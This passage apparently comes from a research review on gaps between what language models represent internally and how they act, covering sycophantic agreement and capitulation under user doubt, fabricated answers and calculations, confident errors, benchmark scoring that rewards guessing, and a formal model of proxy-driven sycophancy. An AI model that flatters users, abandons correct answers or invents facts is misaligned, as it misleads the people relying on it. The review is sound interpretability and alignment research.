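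That flat, high weight on whatever "I" believe is hard to justify as evidence, and weight on a wish is even harder to justify. Shapira and colleagues included prompts such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option, which give no reason to think the option is right. On new questions from the datasets used for pruning, these prompts changed Llama's answer 57.7% of the time and Qwen's 73.6%, at least as often as stated beliefs did. When a system prompt asked the model to consider whether the user's claim was correct before agreeing, Llama's rate fell to 4.3% for wishes but was still 21.8% for stated beliefs. In Qwen, the same system prompt lowered the rate for wishes to 41.8% and barely changed the rate for beliefs. This may not be flattery, since "Please let it be B" is close to an instruction and a model may simply obey it, but in either case the model isn't updating on evidence.

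The private-grader test has a limit here too. It is evidence against the idea that the model works out, in the moment, whether agreement will please someone, but it doesn't rule out habit. Training that rewarded agreement could have left the model inclined to defer to users regardless of who is watching.

Comparing the model with its base version helps show what post-training created and what it strengthened. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with the opinion reworded as a bare statement ("The answer is (B)"). Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions. Their average effect was 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after post-training, on a scale where 1 means a patch fully restores the original answer. The effect of the ten strongest retrieval heads hardly changed, from 0.117 to 0.118.

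A statement in the prompt already changes the answer of a model trained only to predict text, which makes sense because text tends to be consistent with itself. Post-training more than doubled the influence of the attention heads that carry the statement. This could be because post-training rewarded agreement or because it taught the model to pay attention to what users say, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

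In most of these experiments, the model answers with only an option letter. The results therefore don't show what happens when a model reasons at length before it agrees, or whether the right answer appears in that reasoning.

### Agreement, praise and "Are you sure?"

So far, sycophancy has meant adopting a wrong answer the user has stated. The word also covers flattery and backing down when a user expresses doubt, and these behaviors don't seem to work the same way inside a model.

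In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats it. In genuine agreement, the user says 6 and the model repeats that. In sycophantic praise, the model calls the user brilliant, whether or not the user's answer is right. For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between the model's average internal states.

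In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The geometry was similar in four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

Steering also separated the three behaviours. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The separation was weaker, but still present, on harder questions about common misconceptions. The pruning experiment is consistent with this, because removing weights that support factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on uncritical validation of their views.

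When a model agrees with a user, its reply repeats the user's claim whether the claim is true or false, but its internal state differs between the two cases. This difference could mean that the model knows when the user is wrong.

The model probably doesn't know the user is wrong at the moment it chooses to agree. The unsteered model almost never agreed with the false claims in these datasets, so the examples of sycophantic agreement seem to come from replies that the researchers had written. The researchers also took the directions from the end of the sentence, after the false sum. A model can register "18 − 12 = 5" as wrong once it has read it, much as Opus 4.6 registered its misreport after making it. But if the direction for sycophantic agreement only detected falsehood, adding it should have made the model contradict users who were right, and genuine agreement barely changed.

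When the user expresses doubt without offering an alternative, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", there is no preferred answer for an opinion head to carry. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same as for a stated opinion. Some of the others promoted a changed answer under doubt but had the opposite effect under a stated opinion. Several of these heads still encode the model's first, correct answer, and the researchers think they suppress it. If so, this is the closest thing to an override in the research on sycophancy, unless the heads hold only a copy of what the model said before. The evidence also comes from few models. The result held in Mistral, but Gemma 2 9B changed its answer under doubt on only 0.8% of the questions it knew, too few to analyse.

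Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied this kind of pushback in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered questions about common misconceptions in their own words, and then the user expressed polite doubt. Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. The doubt also led Gemma to replace a wrong answer with a right one on 11% of all questions.

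Genadi and colleagues report that linear probes on Gemma's residual stream distinguished capitulation from standing firm with up to 99.6% accuracy. In the paper's examples of contrasting dialogues, everything is the same up to the model's second reply, so a probe can separate them only by using information from that reply, which in one case opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!". The probe detects that the model is giving in, but this doesn't show that the model still represents its first answer as true. The paper also reports that the probe's direction overlaps only a little with directions that earlier work had linked to truthfulness, and that the most influential attention heads attend heavily to the user's words of doubt.

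Steering a small set of these heads away from capitulation reduced the rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Steering with probes on the feed-forward blocks helped much less or made things worse, although those probes were nearly as accurate. A system prompt that told the models to stay truthful improved their first answers, but they still lost 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy after the pushback, compared with 1 or 2 points when the researchers steered the heads. The steered models could still correct their own mistakes. By the paper's figures, the share of all questions on which Gemma corrected itself rose from roughly 11% to roughly 18%, while Llama's share hardly changed.

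## Why does a model answer when it represents that it does not know?

A model can abandon a correct answer when a user politely doubts it. The opposite failure is giving an answer when it doesn't have one. This is a knowledge–behaviour gap only if the model represents that it lacks the fact, so the first step is to look for that representation inside the model.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

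Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a trace in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models supply facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

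They then used sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal state at the last token of each name into features. Each feature got a score for how well it picked out unknown names:

s = f_unknown − f_known,

where f is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find features that work for any kind of name, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. The best ones were in the middle layers.

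One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered names share most of their wording with the real ones, so the second feature can't just be detecting a topic.

Steering these features changed how often models declined to answer. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers added the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along that feature's direction, it declined far fewer. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

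The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own internal vector at those layers, and adding the "unknown" vector also made the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Steering this strong shows that the signal can affect whether the model answers. The change to the weights is better evidence that the model's ordinary refusals depend on the signal.

Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model, so the features for known and unknown names existed before chat training. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, the post-training data included examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. Post-training probably connected the existing features to the new behaviour of refusing.

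The "unknown" feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the position where the model writes its answer, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature lowered their attention even to a known name. A model that represents a name as unknown therefore retrieves less about it. If it answers anyway, it presumably relies mostly on what answers to that kind of question usually look like.

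### A default of declining

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) summarises the findings, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical account.

A "can't answer" circuit is active by default and pushes the model towards a reply that it lacks the information. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for known entities, which suppress that circuit, and the model answers. If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, nothing suppresses the circuit and the model declines to answer.

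The researchers could also make the model answer about Batkin by activating the "known answer" features, or by suppressing the features for an unknown name or for being unable to answer. The model then answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

On this account, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and answers only when it detects familiarity, so it can decline without detecting its own ignorance. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes recognises a person's name but has no other information about them. The name can still activate the "known entity" features and suppress the default, and the model then makes something up.

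The table compares such a misfire with the two ordinary cases and with ignored uncertainty, where the model represents that it does not know but answers anyway.

| Case | Does the model have the fact? | Internal signal | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar name (Michael Jordan) | Yes | "Known", which suppresses the default | Right answer |
| Unfamiliar name (Michael Batkin) | No | "Can't answer" stays active | Declines |
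| Misfire | No | "Known", wrongly | Invention |
| Ignored uncertainty | No | Uncertainty, accurately | Invention |

### A wrong signal or an ignored one?

Only ignored uncertainty is a knowledge–behaviour gap. Anthropic's natural cases, in which a name is familiar but nothing else is, are misfires. The invented chess career and the invented facts about Wilson Brown resemble misfires too, because the researchers falsified the signal and the model's answer followed it.

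When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but they found no evidence of any calculation when they traced its computation. This kind of fabrication is hard to classify because the lack of a calculation doesn't show whether Claude represented that it couldn't do one.

The best evidence for ignored uncertainty comes from a second search by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed every question that a chat model had declined, then compared its internal states before right and wrong answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2, one feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The researchers measured this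 feature just before the reply began, so it can't have been a reaction to a mistake the model had already written.

An AUROC of 0.732 is far from perfect, though, so a model that declined whenever this feature was strong would withhold many right answers. The feature might also partly track how obscure the question is, which a reader could judge from the text alone. And the feature could predict errors without influencing whether the model declines. The steering experiments that affected refusal used the features for known and unknown names, which track whether a name is familiar. Those experiments don't test whether a model's confidence in a particular fact controls whether it answers.

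More direct evidence would be a count of the unknown names for which the "unknown" feature was active and the model answered anyway. Such cases probably exist, because Gemma 2 2B answered many questions about unknown names before any steering, and the feature is active on most such names. But we can't tell from the averages how many of the invented answers were given while the feature was active.

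Attention patterns also contain information about errors. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measured how concentrated each attention head is:

D = log T − H(P),

where T is the number of tokens the head can attend to and H(P) is the entropy of its attention, a measure of how evenly it spreads. With four tokens, a head that attends equally to all of them scores 0, and a head that attends to only one scores log 4, or about 1.39. A probe that combined the scores of all the heads predicted whether answers to trivia questions were right with an AUROC of about 0.84 in each of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

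On a harder set of questions that require several facts, the probe scored 0.78 in Mistral 7B, while perplexity scored 0.55 in earlier work on the same model and dataset. This suggests the model holds information about its errors that perplexity misses. However, van Dijk averaged the attention scores over the tokens of the answer as the model wrote it, so the probe could be detecting signs of guessing in the model's internal activity rather than uncertainty that the model represented before it decided to answer.

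A model's behaviour under other prompts can also indicate whether it ignored its uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording and instructions. They called an error a confabulation if the model gave a confident wrong answer every time. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share of errors on which the model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

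So on most questions that these models never got right, they could express uncertainty but usually didn't unless invited to. Similarly, a small Qwen model always answered YES on the logic puzzles until a better prompt shifted its threshold. The invitation may help an existing signal of uncertainty change the reply.

However, the counting method may make the effect look cleaner than it is. If the model expressed uncertainty even once, under any phrasing, the question was removed from the confabulation group. If the model ever gave the right answer, the question went into a separate group, however often the model also said that it didn't know. The figures therefore can't show whether the invitation made the models decline selectively or just more often, and they are only cross-prompt evidence.

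### Confident errors on facts the model can supply

Ignorance and uncertainty don't always go together, so *HACK* measures them separately. It tests whether the model knows the answer by giving it six attempts under a plain prompt, as Simhi, Herzig and colleagues did, and measures how certain the model is of the wrong answer it gives.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
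| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty misalignment is the most surprising of these. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) described it earlier in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* as CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". To provoke such errors, they put ordinary-looking text before the question, such as a child's request for help with a school project. *HACK* later used a wider range of everyday prompts. Both papers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and also looked at Gemma 2 27B.

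The researchers measured certainty in three ways. The first is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. The third is semantic entropy. To calculate it, they sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how spread out the answers are across the groups. If a model says "Arctic fox" every time, its semantic entropy is low and its certainty is high.

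The researchers counted an answer as certain if its certainty score was above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that came closest to putting all right answers above it and all wrong answers below it, using equal numbers of each. In *HACK*, the base models gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions they had the knowledge to answer, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were above the cut-off, compared with 10% to 40% in the earlier paper.

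In these cases the model shows no uncertainty about its wrong answer, although it has the knowledge to answer correctly under another prompt. It puts a high probability on the wrong token or repeats the wrong answer across samples. A system that declines to answer when output certainty is low will therefore let these errors through. Simhi and colleagues tested three such methods, and all missed a substantial share of the errors.

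Something about some questions consistently leads the model to a confident wrong answer. Right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, so any cut-off will leave some errors on the wrong side by chance, but chance does not explain why the confident errors recur on the same questions. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors on one trivia dataset under two different prompts. Of all the questions with a confident error under either prompt, 27% had one under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%.

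*HACK* also used steering to check the knowledge labels, pushing the model's internal states towards those typical of right answers. This can only help if the model already has the right answer. On trivia questions, steering corrected about 13% to 21% of the errors on facts labelled as known and 5% to 7% of the errors labelled as ignorance. The two groups differ, but steering left most errors in both uncorrected, so it can't confirm the label on any particular question.

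The confident errors may involve uncertainty that the model represents but does not act on. All three measures of certainty depend on the output, so they could miss a signal inside the model. Probes on the models' internal states caught confident errors better than the methods that rely on output certainty or on special prompts, so in at least some of these cases the internal states contain a sign of the error that the output lacks. But when *HACK* tested whether such probes carry over between prompts, it read the states at the last token of the answer. By then, a model might have registered a mistake that it had not represented when it began to write, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done with its tool's result.

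Instruction tuning made the errors look more certain. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2's errors were about as certain at 27 billion parameters as at 9 billion.

### What models say about their own confidence

Users usually can't see token probabilities, so they have to rely on the model's answers. To test how much the familiarity signal affects those answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, with yes or no as the answer. The models leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature to questions about known names made "Yes" less likely, and adding the "known" feature to questions about unknown names made it slightly more likely. The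 signal influences the models' answers about their own knowledge, but not enough to overcome their bias towards "Yes".

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) provides behavioural evidence on newer models. In August 2026, the researchers put 3,000 questions to 14 models, without web search or extended reasoning. The questions were about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer. After each reply, the model had to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

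These are the results for five of the models. Calibration here is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the questions the model answered without qualification. If a model states 80% confidence in a set of answers and gets 30% of them right, the gap for that set is 0.5.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Gave an unqualified false answer | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
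| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 11.1% | 0.58 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 16.0% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 39.4% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 63.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 65.3% | 0.30 |

The models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Reading ability doesn't explain the difference, since nearly all the models could find the missing information when the researchers restored it to the documents. The automated labels somewhat exaggerate the spread compared with human coders' judgements of a sample of the replies.

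GPT-5.4-mini rarely declined to answer, but its calibration was the second best of the 14 models. Its figures imply that only about 12% of its unqualified answers were right, and that its stated confidence in them averaged no more than about 49%. So it often answered without qualification and then, when asked, expressed considerable doubt. This is what one would expect if the model had some information about its own uncertainty but didn't use it to decide whether to answer. However, it expressed the doubt after answering, and the doubt may have formed only once the model had its own answer to assess.

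Stated confidence is also an unreliable measure. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report a confidence of 0 if they had declined to answer, but the typical model did so after only about 36% of its refusals. Many of the other refusals came with a confidence at or near the maximum, perhaps to express confidence in the decision to decline. The researchers therefore left refusals out of the calibration score. Across the 14 models, they found no reliable relationship between how often a model declined to answer and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy, though with so few models they could have missed a moderate one.

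Kim and colleagues compared methods for detecting hallucinations and found that the best source of information depends on the type of error. For confabulations, methods that use a model's verbal expressions of confidence were the worst, and those that use its internal states were the best of the methods based on uncertainty. Confabulations contain no verbal sign of doubt. These results are consistent with a model representing uncertainty that it doesn't express, though the evidence comes only from how well the methods detect errors.

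### Why guessing pays

After training, many models still answer when they are uncertain, even if they have usable information about their uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose argument Şenol and colleagues summarise, blame how developers and researchers score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

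0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

and if it declines, it scores 0. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 30 points and produce 70 false statements. A model that admitted its ignorance each time would score nothing. If developers select and train models for high scores under this rule, they favour guessing whenever there is any chance of being right.

Now suppose that each wrong answer costs a point. The expected score for answering becomes

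0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4,

so declining is better. More generally, if a wrong answer costs k points, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and if it loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. At 30% confidence, guessing scores worse on average than abstaining whenever the penalty is more than 3/7 of a point.

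Kalai and colleagues also argue that some false statements would arise even without this incentive. In their analysis, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes in telling valid statements from invalid ones. They argue that the scoring rule keeps post-training from removing more of these errors.

Under the usual scoring, any chance of being right is enough reason to answer, so a model that guesses at 30% confidence could be using an accurate estimate of its chances. The failure would then lie in the confidence threshold for answering that training has set. This fits the finding that models are more likely to say "I don't know" when they are given permission to. It also fits the wide differences between the models that Şenol and colleagues tested, since developers can reward declining, and the developers of Gemma 2 say they trained for it. But neither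 result shows that benchmark scoring caused the behaviour. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they decline.

A penalty also doesn't prevent errors that the model doesn't represent as likely. Suppose a wrong answer loses a full point, and a misfire or a confident error leads the model to estimate a 90% chance that a false answer is correct. Its expected score for answering is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it would still answer.

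## What would count as one mechanism behind all four?

The four gaps can have similar explanations without sharing one mechanism. A scoring rule that favours guessing rewards a model for answering when it is uncertain. The other gaps could be explained in a similar way, since raters may like replies that agree with them, sound sure or seem helpful. "One mechanism" can mean at least four things, and evidence for a weaker meaning doesn't establish a stronger one.

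### Four strengths of the claim

In the strongest version of the claim, the same components produce all four gaps. One set of attention heads, or one direction in the residual stream, would operate both when a model helps with a dangerous request and when it invents a novelist's birthplace. Chen and colleagues found this kind of overlap within a single gap. Most of Llama's strongest opinion heads were the same whether the user named the wrong answer or only described it.

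In a weaker version, different components perform the same kind of computation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a refusal feature draws attention away from the right option after a user announces a harmful plan. In Gemma 2, the feature for unknown names draws attention away from the name, so the model retrieves less about it. Both features reduce attention to the text that would supply the answer. But they respond to different things and belong to different models, which share no components.

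Gaps could also share a cause in training without sharing a computation. For example, human raters may well reward both agreement and flattery. But Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise are nearly perpendicular, and that steering along the agreement direction barely affects praise. If one reward produced both behaviors, it seems to have produced them through separate computations.

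The weakest version of the single-mechanism claim is that the same description fits every gap. "The model represents the harm, but its output is wrong" fits a chat model that fulfils a harmful request. It also fits Claude 3.5 Haiku when it picks the wrong letter under harm pressure. But the harm signal causes Claude's error, whereas in the chat model it fails to prevent one. Training also plays a different role, since Claude's errors came with post-training, while safety training failed to prevent the chat model from fulfilling the request.

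These versions aren't strictly ordered by strength, because the same attention heads could contribute to two gaps even if pretraining produced one and post-training the other. The fix also depends on which version is true. One intervention inside the model might repair all the gaps if they share components, but developers would have to change what they reward if the gaps share only a cause in training.

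### What each candidate predicts

The override account of sycophancy extends to the other three gaps if a later process overrides an intact signal in each of them. For harm, this means that the model first becomes more likely to refuse, and then a later process shifts it back towards helping. If the harm signal never raised the chance of refusal, the account wouldn't apply, because there would be nothing to override.

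One possible mechanism is a badly placed threshold, which is what made the small Qwen model answer YES to every logic puzzle. If the same problem makes a model fulfil a harmful request, its margin for refusing that request should still be higher than its margin for refusing a harmless one, and shifting the threshold by one fixed amount should correct most of its errors. This explanation fits open-ended factual questions worst, because they have no single threshold to move.

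If context diverts retrieval, as it seems to do through the opinion heads in sycophancy, a repair has to act early, on the context's influence. It is less clear what the model would fail to retrieve for harm and uncertainty. For harm, it could be the sign that a request is dangerous, and for uncertainty, the sign that a name is unfamiliar.

The remaining candidate is that training rewards an observable proxy instead of the real aim. If so, gaps between what a model represents and how it acts should be small before the model is trained on the reward, grow as that training continues, and shrink if developers reward the real aim more accurately. This candidate predicts nothing about layers or heads, so it is compatible with any of the other three.

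### The proxy argument as mathematics

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the training account and calls hallucination "formally isomorphic" to sycophancy, meaning that the same equations describe both once the variables are renamed.

Their agent repeatedly chooses between two replies to a mistaken user, a sycophantic one (S) and an honest one (H). A rater approves of each reply or doesn't, and the agent wants only approval. The true approval rates are p_S and p_H. The agent doesn't know them, and it tries to learn them using a model of the rater that has a single adjustable number, θ:

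P(approval | S) = θ,  P(approval | H) = 1 − θ.

The agent therefore assumes that the two rates add up to 1. If raters approve of 60% of sycophantic replies and 80% of honest ones, no value of θ fits both facts. The agent's model is misspecified, meaning the truth lies outside the possibilities it can represent. It can't represent agreement (the proxy) and honesty as separate qualities that might both earn approval, so it treats evidence for one as evidence against the other.

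Let π be the share of the agent's replies that are sycophantic. The value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ* = π·p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H).

Approval of a sycophantic reply and disapproval of an honest one both count as evidence that agreement is rewarded. The agent chooses the sycophantic reply whenever θ* is above 0.5.

With approval rates of 60% for agreement and 80% for honesty, an agent that always agrees arrives at θ* = 0.6 and keeps agreeing, while one that is always honest arrives at θ* = 0.2 and stays honest. An agent that mixes the two shifts towards agreement if more than 75% of its replies are already sycophantic. Sycophancy can therefore sustain itself even though honesty gets more approval, whereas an agent that tracked the two rates separately would choose honesty. Xu and colleagues call such a self-sustaining habit a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a term from economics.

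If raters approve of only 30% of sycophantic replies and 40% of honest ones, the agent keeps switching between agreement and honesty. Always agreeing gives θ* = 0.3, which favours honesty, and always being honest gives θ* = 0.6, which favours agreement. The argument guarantees honesty only if raters approve of more than half of honest replies (p_H > 0.5) and less than half of sycophantic ones (p_S < 0.5).

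Xu and colleagues account for hallucination by replacing the sycophantic reply with a fluent falsehood and the honest one with a truthful reply that may be less fluent. The agent now confuses fluency with accuracy, and every result still holds.

The two problems are isomorphic because Xu and colleagues used the same one-number model for both. They acknowledge that this step is a conceptual generalisation and not a new theorem. Language models may not hold any such belief about raters, since reward training can simply make better-rewarded replies more likely. If the honest reply were rewarded 80% of the time and the other reply 60%, a learner that kept trying both should drift towards honesty without any belief about what raters want. Xu and colleagues report experiments on six model families that match their predictions, but these experiments measured behaviour, which other learning rules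 might also produce.

The argument also leaves out most of what makes these cases knowledge–behaviour gaps. The agent can give the honest reply, but the equations have no variable for whether it represents the user as wrong, so it will behave the same way whether or not it does. At best, the equations explain why a bad habit persists, but not why it contradicts the model's internal states.

### Does the argument extend to harm?

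The same relabelling seems to work for a harmful request if compliance replaces agreement and refusal replaces honesty. But refusal is right only for some requests, so the agent's model of approval has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of requests are harmless. Raters approve of 90% of the occasions when the agent helps with a harmless request and 20% of those when it helps with a harmful one. They approve of 90% of refusals of harmful requests. An agent that learns about harmful requests separately will refuse them, because refusal is approved more than half the time and compliance less than half. But suppose it uses one θ for all requests and always helps. It then gets

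θ* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83,

and goes on helping with everything.

This describes the harm gap fairly well, since a model could represent harmfulness and still leave it out of its estimate of what earns approval. But leaving out a variable is a different mistake from putting agreement and honesty on one scale, so the extension needs a new misspecified model.

It doesn't match the behaviour of chat models very well either. They normally refuse plainly harmful requests, but an agent with one θ for everything would not. They also refuse some harmless requests that contain alarming words, which a simple bias towards helping can't explain. The typical wording of harmful requests might be a better proxy, but using it would require changing the agent's model yet again. Xu and colleagues had to make such a change for strategic deception, where their agent misjudges the risk of being caught.

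Even a perfect formal match wouldn't show that the behaviors share a circuit in the network. A weight on a spring and a current in an electrical circuit can obey the same equation, but replacing the spring doesn't change the current. The equations in *Epistemic Traps* describe replies, approval and beliefs, not layers or attention heads, so a network could satisfy them for sycophancy and hallucination with one set of heads or with two unconnected sets. The equations could support a claim about a shared cause in training if the real rewards and learning process resemble those in the paper's model.

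### A gap that base models already have

If human approval creates these gaps, base models shouldn't have them. Floro and Benedetto (2026) provide a test in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*. In one of their questions, a festival must choose between two equally experienced speakers on Feng Shui, a Chinese person and a Caucasian American, and a third option says either could be chosen. The benchmark they use counts the Chinese speaker as the right answer. They separately ask which identity is most closely associated with Feng Shui.

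They tested 66 cultural items on four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table shows how often each model chose the related identity when asked about the association and when asked to make the decision.

| Model | Base: association / decision | Base gap (points) | Tuned: association / decision | Tuned gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 81% / 25% | 56 | 85% / 27% | 59 |
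| Gemma-2-9B | 91% / 59% | 32 | 89% / 26% | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% / 44% | 36 | 84% / 61% | 23 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 94% / 48% | 46 | 93% / 71% | 22 |

Instruction tuning widened the gap in two models and narrowed it in the other two. The average gap was 43 points before tuning and 42 after. So a gap of this kind can arise without post-training, which doesn't reliably widen it.

Floro and Benedetto also found two or three attention heads in the middle layers of each model that link an identity to a cultural item. They located the heads in the tuned models, then blocked this link in both the base and tuned versions. This reduced the related identity's influence on the decision by 9% to 23.5% in all eight models. That influence was much stronger after tuning. In Mistral-7B, the related identity shifted the log-odds of the decision by 0.044 in the base version and by 3.45 in the tuned one.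 The researchers conclude that tuning amplifies a mechanism that pretraining created.

Blocking the same heads also weakened the models' answers to the association question by 5% to 42%. Since the heads help with both tasks, their existence alone can't explain why a model uses the association in one task but not the other.

This is cross-prompt evidence, and "either" isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who knows where Feng Shui comes from could still think that two equally experienced speakers are equally suitable. Floro and Benedetto treat that as a separate question and follow the benchmark's labels. The base models also preferred the related identity only weakly, giving it 51% to 55% of the probability they assigned to the two identities in the decision, so small differences may have determined many of their choices.

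The other gaps don't show one consistent effect of post-training. Base Llama already had most of the opinion heads, and base models gave confident wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly under another prompt, but Claude's errors under harm pressure occurred only after post-training.

The proxy account could also cover base models if pretraining counts as rewarding a proxy, since it rewards likely text and not true text. But an account this broad rules out very little, because nearly all training uses some observable stand-in for what developers want.

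### Information that never reaches the model's reports

Another possibility is that a model encodes some information, and even uses it, without that information reaching the internal states that control what it can report. A probe could then detect the information even though the reply showed no sign of it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for the states that govern reports. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a vector for each word in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

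J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

J_ℓ is the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ on the final layer, at the same position and later ones. Averaging picks out what a model is generally disposed to output rather than what affects its output in one particular text. Multiplying an internal state by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores produces a ranked list of words. The logit lens converts the internal state into token scores without multiplying it by J_ℓ first.

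Typically about 25 of these word vectors are active at once. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states, but they have a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, replacing the "soccer" vector with the "rugby" vector changed the answer to rugby. They then split the model's representations of concepts into a part made of word vectors and a remainder. Swapping the word-vector part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variation.

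A model can also use information that is missing from these states. The researchers gave Claude passages with lines of a fixed width. Claude continued them and broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65.

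Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a related case in which the information does reach these states, but some tasks don't depend on it. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

So information can guide behaviour without being reportable, and a direct question can make it reportable. This may be why models, when asked, often show knowledge they didn't use before. But other accounts could explain the same pattern, since a new prompt can also move a threshold or redirect attention.

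A model may not voice information even when it reaches the reportable states. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model argued for the option in 88% of cases. Its objection was available for report but did not control the reply. When they instead started the reply with a factual error or a preference that clearly didn't fit a person in the prompt, the model defended that opening only 3% of the time.

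Signs of danger can reach these states early. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, words such as "dangerous" and "WARNING" appear in the lens while the post-trained model is still reading the message. A harmful request that the model goes on to fulfil would be a better test for the harm gap. If information about the harm never becomes reportable, such words should be missing from the lens during that request, even when a probe can detect the harm.

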